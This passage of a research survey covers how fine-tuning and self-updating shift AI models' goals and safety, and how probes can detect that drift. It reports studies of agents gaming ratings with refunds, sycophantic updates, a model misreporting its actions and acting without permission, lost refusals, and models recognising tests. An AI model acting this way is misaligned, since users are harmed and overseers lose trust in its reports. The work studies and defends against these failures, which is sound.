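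Some behaviours, such as flattery in some runs, got worse early in training and then partly recovered, while the model's internal distance from the original kept growing. So a score can move back towards its old value while the model moves further from its old state. However, the internal measure doesn't show how the new state will affect behaviour. The correlation was negative for flattery and power-seeking, so the same change in the ratio can go with better behaviour for one concept and worse for another.

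This study shows that harmless training can change behaviour that the training task does not test. However, each model learned only one new task, so there is no accuracy matrix to compare with the 15 measures. Several of the measures that come closest to goals, such as preference for power or for avoiding shutdown, also rely on the model's stated preferences, which might differ from its choices when it has to act as an agent.

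### Safety as one more old task

If fine-tuning erodes safety, one remedy is to make safety one of the tasks a continual learner must retain. *Beyond Static Models* already treats continual alignment as a stage of continual learning, alongside further pre-training and fine-tuning. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) puts the remedy into practice. In its set-up, a company first trains a model on a safety dataset (task 1), and a customer then uploads data for further training (task 2).

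Let θ(safe) be the model's weights after the first task and θ* its weights after the second. The aim is

L(θ*) ≈ L(θ(safe))

where L is the loss on the safety dataset. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the dataset's safe responses, so the model has retained safety if it still predicts them about as well as before. The dataset had 10,000 prompts. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals, and half were harmless requests that merely looked dangerous.

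Their most reliable method was dark experience replay. It stores some safety prompts together with the raw output scores that the safe model gave for them. During the second task, it adds a penalty for any change in those scores:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × (new scores − stored scores)²

λ sets the strength of the penalty. A second method, learning without forgetting, penalizes changes in the model's internal activations on the customer's own data and stores no safety prompts. The table gives results for Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, after training on school mathematics. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely, averaged over three test sets. The last two columns come from a harder version of the experiment, in which a tenth of the customer's data was harmful.

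| Training method | Attack success | Maths problems solved | Attack success, harmful data added | Safe prompts refused, harmful data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 76.7% | 1.3% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 2.3% | 14.4% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.7% | 3.0% |

This is a large benefit for a small loss of skill. A model that helps with two-thirds of harmful requests after a course in school mathematics is dangerous, whatever its goals. The safety score detects this failure because the safety dataset contains the kind of prompt on which the model fails. When the harmful share of the data rose to a fifth, attack success jumped to 55.6 percent with learning without forgetting, while replay held it at 3.5 percent. However, the model trained with replay refused many more safe prompts than the model trained with ordinary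 fine-tuning, perhaps partly because the stored examples, as Alssum and colleagues describe them, are all unsafe requests with refusals.

By the equality argument, however, this loss, like any other old-task score, cannot detect a change confined to prompts outside the safety dataset. The three attack test sets come from different sources than the training data, so they test more than the definition of retention requires, but they also consist of harmful requests.

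Emergent misalignment appears mainly in answers to harmless questions. Rao and colleagues tested their misaligned models on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, and found no strong sign of a problem. A model could therefore keep refusing to explain how to build a weapon while giving a bored user a dangerous suggestion. Replaying refusals might well reduce this kind of misalignment, and no one has shown that it would not. But a constant loss on the safety dataset would not show whether it had.

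### When safety is missing from the table

Many continual-learning studies leave safety out of the accuracy matrix. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models on four tasks in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. They calculated backward transfer for these tasks and separately measured attack success, averaged over the four checkpoints.

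| Model and training method | Backward transfer (points) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1, ordinary fine-tuning | +0.2 | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5, ordinary fine-tuning | −1.7 | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5, selected examples | −1.8 | 10.2% |
| Qwen3, ordinary fine-tuning | −18.5 | 16.6% |

LLaMA-3.1 showed no forgetting on backward transfer, yet it complied with nearly half of the harmful requests. The two versions of Qwen2.5 look the same on backward transfer but differ more than threefold in attack success. Qwen3 forgot far more of its tasks than LLaMA-3.1 did but remained much safer. The selected examples are those that would change the weights by a moderate amount. Bach and colleagues found that examples with unusually large effects on the weights reduced safety the most.

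This is direct evidence that a standard continual-learning metric can stay near zero while important behaviour changes. A column for harmful requests would have exposed the problem here, but objective drift is harder to expose when nobody knows which column to add.

Bach and colleagues also propose a measure of alignment drift that goes beyond the current attack-success rate. It builds on VISAGE, an existing score for how firmly a model's safety holds when its weights change. The tester shifts the weights by an amount a in a random direction and records attack success S(a) in percent, then repeats this for many amounts and 100 directions. VISAGE is the average of 100 − S(a), leaving out shifts that make every attack succeed. Drift is the fall in this score since the start:

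drift after task t = VISAGE(original model) − VISAGE(model after task t)

In one test, Qwen2.5 began with a VISAGE score of 78.5. Training on examples with large effects on the weights lowered the score to 48.8, a drift of 29.7, while training on moderate examples lowered it to 65.5, a drift of 13.0. A model that still refuses harmful requests but has a low score may be close to losing its refusals, so a developer could use the score as a warning before the next update. But VISAGE varies the weights and keeps the kind of prompt fixed, so the score would not change if a model began to give harmful answers to harmless questions but refused harmful requests as firmly as before.

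### A changed goal, persona or habit

The experiments on misaligned answers do not show exactly what changed. Many researchers explain the effect as a change of persona, the character a model plays when it answers. A model learns many characters from its original training text, including villains and cynics, and fine-tuning on harmful answers may make one of them more likely to appear.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing activity along these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding this activity to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 percent. Vetter and colleagues likewise produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in four open models by strengthening single internal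 features. These results suggest that fine-tuning made an existing character more prominent and taught the model little that was new.

The character isn't always consistent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned, so asking a model about its values is not a reliable test. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. Some harmful answers would then result more from this damage than from bad intentions.

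Under the behavioural definition of an objective, a persona can also have a goal. If a character consistently steered towards harm across many situations, "cause harm" would count as its objective because it would predict the character's choices well. The published rates of misaligned answers are too low to fit that description. With the coding prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers a quarter of the time, so "be helpful" still predicts most of what it did. It is more accurate to say that the training made harmful answers common in one kind of context, which is why Dubiński and colleagues speak of conditional personas.

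The eight questions also can't distinguish a goal from a habit, because each calls for a single reply. A model with a harmful goal would try another route if the first one failed, which a model with only a habit of writing harmful sentences would not do. The agent tests of MacDiarmid and colleagues come closer because they involve a series of actions, and those are the tests on which misalignment outlasted the safety training. For the chat models, the evidence supports a narrower claim than objective drift, which is that an update can make a model's answers much more harmful in situations the usual tests leave out while barely changing its scores on those tests.

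## Self-updating agents and deployed systems

The models in the fine-tuning experiments changed only when a researcher trained them. Other agents update themselves by learning from the tasks they have just done. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe such an agent by four parts that it can change:

θ = (M, mem, T, W)

M is the language model, including its weights. The memory, mem, is a store of notes and past episodes that the agent consults in later tasks. T is its set of tools, which are programs that it writes for itself or downloads. W is its workflow, the sequence of steps it follows, such as drafting three answers and then choosing one. After a task, an update rule f takes the record of what the agent did, τ, and the feedback it received, r, and produces the next version:

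θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

A self-updating agent's memory, tools and workflow can change while its weights stay fixed, and the changes last into later sessions. The earlier contrast between weight changes and drift within one session doesn't cover this case. Such lasting changes count as learning here, so a checkpoint of a self-updating agent has to include its memory, tools and workflow as well as its weights.

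### Old-task scores for self-updating agents

Researchers can compute an accuracy matrix from such checkpoints much as they do for a network. A checkpoint must not update itself during the test, or it could learn from the test tasks. To find which part caused a change, researchers can let one part update and keep the other three fixed.

The matrix cannot detect objective drift whichever part of the agent changes, because the equality proof depends only on what the agent does. Suppose a language model plays the coin game with fixed weights and a notebook. After the levels with pits, the notebook contains the advice "look for the coin." After the levels with enemies, the agent replaces this with "run to the right-hand wall." On the old levels, following either note leads to the coin, so the scores match.

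Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, measured old-task performance for all four parts. At stage t, their measure for an agent in state A is its average loss on tasks from earlier stages:

L_old(A) = Σ α(i) × L(i)(A), summed over i = 1, …, t−1

L(i) is the expected loss on tasks from stage i, and the weights α(i) add up to 1. If an update raises L_old, the paper calls the result capability erosion. When the loss is one minus accuracy and the weights are equal, the rise in L_old is the average fall in accuracy on earlier tasks from row t−1 of the matrix to row t.

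They compared ordinary updating with a version that protects what the agent already has, for example by keeping notes in memory that have repeatedly proved useful. The table gives some of the final scores on old tasks.

| Part that changed | Old tasks | Ordinary updating | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Simple customer-service tasks | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Tools (stored reasoning skills) | Algebra | 82.6% | 84.4% |
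| Weights | Anatomy questions | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| Memory | Three areas of mathematics | 81.6% | 83.3% |

The memory agents had scored 83.9 percent before the new tasks, so ordinary updating lowered their score by 2.3 points, and protection prevented most of that loss.

All these numbers are success rates on old kinds of task, and Yu and colleagues state that they study lost competence rather than lost safety. Their measures could not show whether an agent had become more likely to deceive a customer, for instance, unless the deception changed its success rate on the test tasks.

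Their mathematics also suggests why protection can fail to prevent objective drift. They start from a state that is locally the best for the old tasks and take a small step of size η that improves the new task. If g is the gradient of the new task's loss, the old loss rises by about

(η²/2) × gᵀHg

where H describes how sharply the old loss curves upwards in each direction. Suppose an agent has two weights. The first affects its play on old levels, and the second affects only what it does about a coin on a ledge. With curvatures of 4 and 0, a gradient of 1 for each weight and η = 0.1, the old loss rises by 0.02, all of it because of the first weight. The second weight moves just as far at no cost.

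For weights, the protection is a penalty proportional to Σ F(i) × (change in weight i)², where F(i) estimates how important weight i was to earlier tasks. If that estimate uses only old levels, the second weight has an importance of zero and can change freely. The workflow protection might do better, because it gives the system that rewrites the workflow reminders of the original task's core objectives. But the experiments did not test whether those reminders preserve the agent's choices in new situations.

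### Safety before and after an update

Shao and colleagues measured safety instead. They use the term misevolution for self-updating that leads to unintended or harmful results. To study changes in weights, they tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems, solves them and learns from automatic checks of its answers. All the models responded less safely to harmful requests after this training, although the data they generated contained nothing explicitly harmful. In a longer run with tests every ten steps, safety declined gradually. Some of the models started as base models, which have had little training in refusing requests, so their decline may not be the loss of an established goal.

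The change was easier to recognize in a second kind of agent, which learns to operate a computer. After training itself, this agent no longer avoided phishing websites, and it carried out harmful instructions that it had refused before.

The memory experiment used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on 50 software problems over three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts into memories. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with and without these memories. With the memories, the refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent and the attack success rate rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent, although the model's weights had not changed.

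This comparison changed the instructions as well as the memory. The prompt without memories described the model only as a helpful coding assistant, while the prompt with memories also included an instruction to use strategies from past successes to complete the current task. When the researchers added that the memories were for reference only and that the agent must decide independently, refusals rose to 66.9 percent. The wording of the prompt therefore affects refusals, and a control with the same instructions but irrelevant notes would help show how much the memories themselves contributed.

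An automatic search ran for 20 rounds to improve the workflow that a system based on Qwen2.5-72B used to solve coding problems. The resulting workflow generated three independent answers and selected among them. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, and attack success rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent. Selection alone could cause a drop in refusals of this size. If each attempt independently had a 36.3 percent chance of being a refusal, and the system always chose an answer over a refusal, it would refuse 0.363³, or 4.8 percent, of the time. Three attempts at the same request probably agree more often than independent attempts would, so selection may not explain the whole drop. But the calculation shows that a system can become much less safe without any change in the model's own tendencies.

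The tool experiments have no comparable scores from before an update. Across eight models, agents that wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one acted unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average. When the researchers asked agents to turn downloaded projects containing hidden malicious code into tools, even the best model refused in only 7.28 percent of cases. A lack of skill could explain these failures to notice danger.

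The main results do not include task scores for the same agents before and after their updates, so they don't establish that safety fell while ordinary scores held up. The workflow experiment comes closest to showing this, because the researchers selected the workflow that scored best on HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, so its coding score probably did not fall. For memory, the two studies together suggest the same pattern, with old-task accuracy falling by 2.3 points in one and refusals falling by 45 points in the other, but they used different agents, models and memory systems. Running both sets of tests on the same checkpoints would provide the missing comparison.

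### A new goal or a new belief

One of the misevolution experiments looks more like a change of objective. A customer-service agent held 100 rounds of simulated conversations and stored the ratings it received. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test queries. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

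In a related test, researchers gave leading models hand-written memories in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 percent of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action with a good record over one that served the people involved. Without the memories, none of the models behaved unsafely. One medical agent with memories offered a gunshot victim only reassurance and breathing exercises.

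The goal may have stayed the same. In the customer-service version of this test, the prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. An agent that sought high ratings all along would start to offer refunds once it learned that refunds earn them. Its beliefs would have changed but not its goal, as when an agent avoids ledges because it expects them to collapse. To tell a changed belief from a changed goal, a tester could give the agent good evidence that refunds now lower ratings. If it still offered them, a goal of giving refunds would predict its behaviour better than a goal of high ratings. Average ratings could not reveal the problem in either case, and might make it look like an improvement.

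### How researchers now evaluate memory-based agents

Memory makes one useful control easy, because a researcher can erase it and run the same agent again. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) builds its evaluation around this comparison:

effect of memory = performance with accumulated memory − performance after a reset

It proposes using such comparisons to test whether agents retain what they learned, adapt to changes and transfer experience to new tasks. To locate a failure, it checks in turn whether the experience is still stored, whether the agent can retrieve it, whether the agent uses it and whether using it helps. These measures all concern task performance. The same comparison would work for probes of an agent's goals, and the test with hand-written memories already used it this way.

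The scores of memory-based agents are also noisy. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, studied systems that repeatedly revise their own memory design and keep a revision if its score on a set of questions improves. They separated each change in score into repairs, which are wrong answers that become right, and regressions, which are right answers that become wrong:

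change in accuracy = (repairs − regressions) / number of questions

As in the coin-game example with 100 gains and 110 losses, a small net change can hide many individual ones. Even with no revision at all, some answers changed when the researchers repeated a test: about 3 percent in systems scored by word overlap, and about a tenth in systems scored by a language model. Between 50 and 96 percent of accepted steps changed the score by less than two standard deviations of this noise. For one system, two standard deviations came to 4.7 points, so a drop of 2.3 points in a single test of that system would mean little. (The drop that Yu and colleagues found is an average over six settings, which should reduce the noise.)

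Fang and colleagues improved one system by repeating its tests and accepting a revision only if lasting repairs outnumbered lasting regressions. This also raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points on questions the system had not used for its revisions. The same question-by-question record could help locate drift, but only if some questions distinguish the old goal from the new one.

Safety tests have a related weakness. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers and concluded that a score taken at one moment cannot show whether a fix removed the cause of an action or only blocked the action. For example, a filter might stop the customer-service agent from issuing one bad refund but leave the memory that prompted it. Deleting that memory might not be enough if the agent had already turned it into a general rule. They call for tests that track stored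 information through later updates, and found little evidence on whether repairs last once an agent resumes learning.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Developers also update deployed models, and a flawed update can reach many people before anyone spots the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened with GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. An update that reached users on April 24 and 25, 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

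Before the launch, the model had generally done well on offline evaluations in areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and none of the evaluations used for launch decisions tracked it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI followed the positive results and launched the update. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began to restore the previous version.

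The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably increased the sycophancy further. If so, the A/B test had the same weakness as the engineer's faulty labels in the earlier code-judging example. A model that had learned to please people could score well with those same people, so more testing of this kind might only have strengthened the case for launch.

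"Please the user" fits the new behaviour better than "help the user", but the model may instead have learned an agreeable style that it used even where it pleased nobody. A better test would include users who clearly prefer blunt criticism, because flattery would be unlikely to win their approval. OpenAI's account is also an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it can't establish which of them caused the shift. Separate runs, each leaving out one change, would be better evidence.

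### A release stopped by alignment tests

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) in the *Wall Street Journal*. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

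Measuring only the model's ability to complete tasks would have shown progress. Separate alignment tests exposed the regressions because they measured how the model went about its work. Those tests changed an important decision, whereas the GPT-4o update went ahead without a test for the behaviour that mattered.

The comparison between OpenAI's new model and its predecessor is weaker evidence of objective drift. If OpenAI didn't train the new model from its predecessor's weights, the two are not checkpoints of one learner. A more capable agent might also overstep its authority more often because it gets further into each task and has more chances to do so. A capability control would give both models the same opportunities, check that each could recognize the limits of its permission, and then compare their choices. False reports need a similar check, since a model may lose track of what it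 did without trying to deceive anyone.

Public cases can't show how often updates change an agent's goal, because only detected changes become public. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it appeared in ordinary conversation. A change that appeared only in response to an unusual cue, as in the experiments on conditional misalignment, could go unnoticed for much longer.

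## Probes that put the agent in new situations

To find a changed goal before users do, a developer has to test the agent in situations that its training left out. Continual-learning researchers have already proposed such tests. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, argued that total reward reveals too little about a continual learner and proposed seven "probe questions" to go with it. One concerns cause and effect, which a researcher could test by disturbing single objects in the environment. Another concerns how the agent copes outside its training distribution. Researchers would put it in unfamiliar environments throughout its lifetime, then measure how much reward it earns without further training and how much practice it needs to learn something new.

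Researchers have only partly adopted this proposal. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* compares the metrics of seven benchmarks and lists a generalization score for only one, which is based on the cooperative card game Hanabi. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* describes two benchmarks that test trained robot controllers in altered environments, but only after the controllers have stopped learning. *Simple Recipe Works* comes closer by comparing success at the first and last checkpoints on tasks outside the training sequence. *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) still reports only return, forgetting and transfer. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) call generalization without retraining "relatively underexplored" for continual learners that use a learned model of the world. Their test measures how accurately such models predict what happens in unfamiliar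 rooms.

Even if researchers fully adopted the evaluations that Khetarpal and colleagues proposed, changes of goal would still be hard to recognize, because those evaluations measure reward. An agent that earns little reward in a new environment may have lost a skill or may be pursuing a different goal. To tell which, a tester has to design situations around particular goals and record what the agent chooses.

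### Building the probes

The tester first writes down the intended goal and the likely alternatives. In the coin game, the intended goal is "reach the coin", and the alternatives are "reach the wall" and "move right". The tester should finish this list before seeing any results, because it is easy to think up a goal afterwards that fits whatever the agent did.

The tester then builds levels in which these goals lead to different actions. Levels with the coin on a ledge, as in the earlier example, distinguish a coin-seeker from the other two agents. To distinguish those two from each other, the tester can start the agent in the middle of a level with a wall on the left, open ground on the right and a coin on a ledge overhead. A coin-seeker climbs, a wall-seeker goes left and an agent that just moves right goes right. In every level, the tester should place the coin well off the other routes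 so that no agent picks it up by accident. The tester should also vary the ledge height, scenery and enemies to check that the agent isn't reacting to one of those instead.

Next, a companion test called the capability control checks whether the agent could have pursued the intended goal. In this example, it uses the same ledges, but the agent has to climb them to reach the wall, where the coin lies as it did in training. All three goals now require climbing, so an agent that fails these levels has trouble climbing.

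Abilities other than climbing could also fail. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* notes that a wrong action can result from poor memory, poor prediction, a poor comparison of outcomes or poor planning. Only the comparison of outcomes has much to do with goals. The tester can rule out a failure of memory by keeping the coin in view throughout. The tester can also put some coins on solid ground in a side passage, in case the agent expects ledges to collapse, and make some detours only a few steps long, in case it plans badly. If the agent runs past the coin in all these levels, a changed goal becomes the most likely explanation.

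Finally, the tester runs the same levels on the checkpoints from before and after the update. Khetarpal and colleagues find it somewhat unnatural to test a continual learner in a separate phase during which it can't learn. This is a small problem for software, because the tester can run a frozen copy while the original keeps learning.

### Four explanations for a probe result

As in the two-object mazes, the tester should record which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither. The table shows invented results for 100 ledge levels and 100 control levels. The last column shows whether the tester can predict the agent's choices on some levels from its choices on others.

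| | Coin first | Wall first | Neither | Control levels passed | Choices predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 95 | 3 | 2 | 97 | Yes |
| After: unchanged goal | 94 | 4 | 2 | 96 | Yes |
| After: changed goal | 10 | 87 | 3 | 96 | Yes |
| After: lost skill | 12 | 5 | 83 | 14 | Yes |
| After: incoherent behaviour | 46 | 41 | 13 | 95 | No |

If the tester recorded only how often the agent got the coin, the changed goal and the lost skill would look almost the same, with scores of 10 and 12. The other columns distinguish them by showing that the agent with the changed goal climbs well when it needs to, while the agent that lost the skill keeps jumping at the ledge and falling off. When an update damages both the goal and the skill, the agent fails the control levels, and the tester can't interpret its choices until it has relearned to climb.

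An agent that chooses the coin and the wall equally often may value the two about equally rather than be behaving incoherently. In that case its choices should depend on the effort required, so that it takes the coin more often when the ledge is low and less often when the ledge is high. If its choices depend on neither effort nor anything else the tester can identify, no goal predicts them well, and the agent no longer has an objective in the sense used here.

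### How many probes are needed

Kaplan (2026) complains in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that most studies of drift report a single rate without saying how large a change they could have missed. The usual standard is a test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, which raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when nothing has changed and detects a real change 80 percent of the time. The smallest change a test can detect that reliably is 2.8 standard errors.

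Suppose the share of intended choices falls from 95 to 85 percent. If each checkpoint faces its own n probes, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15) / n]

Setting 2.8 standard errors equal to 0.10 and solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.10² ≈ 137

or about 140 probes per checkpoint. Raising the power to 90 percent takes about 185. Small changes cost far more, and a fall from 95 to 93 percent takes about 2,200.

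Running both checkpoints on the same levels and comparing the results level by level usually reduces the number of levels needed. If the agent stops taking the coin on 10 levels in 100 and doesn't start taking it on any others, about 76 levels are enough. If it stops on 12 in 100 and starts on 2, the net fall is the same, but the tester needs about 107 levels.

These figures assume that the probes are independent. One level in 140 colour schemes is closer to a single probe than to 140. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, and found that the similarity between wordings multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. With an increase that large, a test that needs 140 independent probes would need about 410. The eight standard questions on emergent misalignment have the same problem. A researcher can collect thousands of answers to them, but Kaplan points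 out that only the eight questions count as independent. Small differences on that test for one model and one update are therefore weak evidence, even with thousands of answers.

The tester should also check the test itself, using a null test and a positive control. In a null test, the tester runs the same checkpoint twice, and any difference should be due to chance. Kaplan did this for 40 model versions on the self-interest questions, and the 95 percent interval excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance. Readings of one unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so the two checkpoints being compared should run on the same server. In a positive control, the tester creates a known change and checks that the probes detect it. For the coin game, the tester could train a copy of the agent on levels that reward touching the wall.

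Further training can change a model's behaviour regardless of what the training data contains. When Kaplan trained a version of Llama on correct medical advice, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 points. To find out what the harmful content added, Kaplan compared models trained on bad advice with a copy trained for just as long on good advice. A team that suspects one part of its new data could make the same kind of comparison, using a copy trained for just as long with that part replaced by harmless data.

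If the probes reveal no change, the tester should report how large a change they could have missed. For example, if the agent makes the intended choice in 95 percent of 140 independent probes at each of two checkpoints, the 90 percent confidence interval for the change runs from about −4 to +4 percentage points. That result makes a fall of 10 points very unlikely but is compatible with a fall of 3.

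An average over different kinds of probe can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested a model on seven kinds of behaviour before and after training on harmful medical advice. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But answers to self-interest questions got worse by about 18 points, and acceptance of human oversight fell by about 16, although the oversight result was borderline.

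### Small losses over many updates

A continual learner may go through dozens of updates, and a team that compares each checkpoint only with the one before it can miss a large change that builds up slowly. Suppose the share of intended choices starts at 95 percent and falls by 2 percentage points with every update. The table shows what the team would see with 140 separate probes per checkpoint.

| Update | Intended choices | Fall since the previous checkpoint | In standard errors | Fall since the approved checkpoint | In standard errors |
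|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 2 points | 0.7 | 2 points | 0.7 |
| 5 | 85% | 2 points | 0.5 | 10 points | 2.8 |
| 10 | 75% | 2 points | 0.4 | 20 points | 4.9 |
| 20 | 55% | 2 points | 0.3 | 40 points | 8.7 |

A rolling baseline compares each checkpoint with the previous one. No single step comes near the roughly two standard errors needed for significance. Over 20 updates, the team should expect between one and two alarms, but it would expect one even if nothing had changed. It would probably dismiss them, although the agent now makes the intended choice only slightly more than half the time.

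Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed baseline, such as the last one the team examined thoroughly and approved, makes the fall visible. By the fifth update the fall reaches 10 points, which the test detects four times in five. Repeating the test after every update makes a false alarm more likely, but the team can keep the risk of any false alarm in 20 tests near 5 percent by raising the threshold to about three standard errors. The expected fall passes that threshold at the sixth update. The team should score the approved checkpoint on many more than 140 probes, because an error in its score would affect every later comparison.

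The rolling baseline is still useful for finding which update caused a sudden change. Standard metrics already involve a choice of baseline. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* finds that benchmarks measure forgetting from different starting points.

Anything that scores the answers should stay fixed too. A language model used as a judge may have biases, but they largely cancel when it rates both checkpoints in the same way. Replacing the judge halfway through a series of updates could change the scores in a way that looks like drift. Kaplan recommends keeping every answer, which would let the team rescore the whole series with a better judge.

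### Rivals and settings left out of the plan

Probes distinguish only the goals they were built to distinguish. If an update taught the coin agent to collect yellow things, it would still climb to every yellow coin on a ledge and pass, until a tester added a yellow gem and the agent went for that too. Similarly, GPT-4o passed after training on poisonous fish recipes until Dubiński and colleagues asked the matched fishing questions. A large "neither" column, or choices that no listed goal predicts, can suggest that the tester has missed a rival goal. But the probes can't detect a rival that agrees with the intended goal on every one of them. Searching automatically for revealing situations can make the probes depend less on the tester's imagination.

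The model's settings can matter as much as the questions. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. The probes instead tested whether the model would turn down chances to gain more resources, access or autonomy than its task required. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers, relative to a copy trained only on correct advice.

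| Harmful share of training answers | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75 percent harmful answers was indistinguishable from the copy trained on good advice. With reasoning off, the same weights had a rate of acceptable answers 30 points lower. Even a few sentences of reasoning, often cut off before the end, reduced the change at that proportion of harmful answers from 21 points to 5. The model's reasoning was about as acceptable as its answers, so it wasn't reaching a selfish conclusion and then concealing it.

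An operator who shortens or turns off reasoning to save money could expose a change that the probes missed. The stated range of situations therefore has to include the settings in which people will run the model, and the tester should run the probes in each. The evidence covers only what a model says it would do in a chat, and most of the doses had a single training run. It does not show that the model would act on those preferences when it runs as an agent.

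### Probes that leak into training

A probe loses its value if the agent trains on it. If the coin agent fails the ledge levels and a developer adds those levels to its training, the agent may learn to seek coins again, or it may learn only to climb ledges that have coins on them and otherwise run for the wall. Both versions would pass the ledge levels. Those levels are now part of the old-task distribution, so the equality proof applies to them as it does to the pits and enemies.

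Training on material similar to a probe can have the same effect even if nobody copies the probe itself, as with the chat-like safety training that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied. No known study has measured how quickly probes for an agent's goal become less effective with reuse, so this is the closest available evidence.

Leakage can happen even if no probe enters the training data, because teams use probe results to decide which checkpoint to keep. Suppose ten checkpoints each make the intended choice 90 percent of the time and are tested on 140 probes. If their chance errors are independent, the best will score about 94 percent on average, so the team that picks it will overestimate its performance. If the checkpoints' true rates differ, repeated selection favours those that do well on these particular probes, regardless of how they behave in other situations.

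Kaplan's study illustrates the value of new questions. The preliminary run had suggested that self-interest was worth a closer look, so Kaplan wrote a fresh set of questions for the main experiment, and the drop shrank from about 18 points to 12. The first estimate was imprecise, and some shrinkage is normal when researchers select a result because it was large. A developer can do the same by keeping one set of probes for everyday use and a second for release decisions, and by replacing the second set once its results have influenced training.

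### Models that recognize a test

A language model may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. The coin agent is too simple to tell, but current language models can. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability of rating a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best. Needham and colleagues had reported scores of up to 0.83 in 2025, and up to 0.95 on agent sessions.

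These studies measure whether a model can recognize a test when asked. Evidence is mixed on whether models notice tests unprompted and act differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses training by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced covert misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognizing tests better. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

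However, Kaplan cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that behaviour changed little when reasoning models said they were being tested. In Kaplan's own results, the questions that looked most like tests showed no more drift than the others. One version of the model mentioned tests on 75 percent of the probes yet showed no measurable drift. But Kaplan did not study a model that deliberately hides a change, which is the case where recognising a test would do the most damage.

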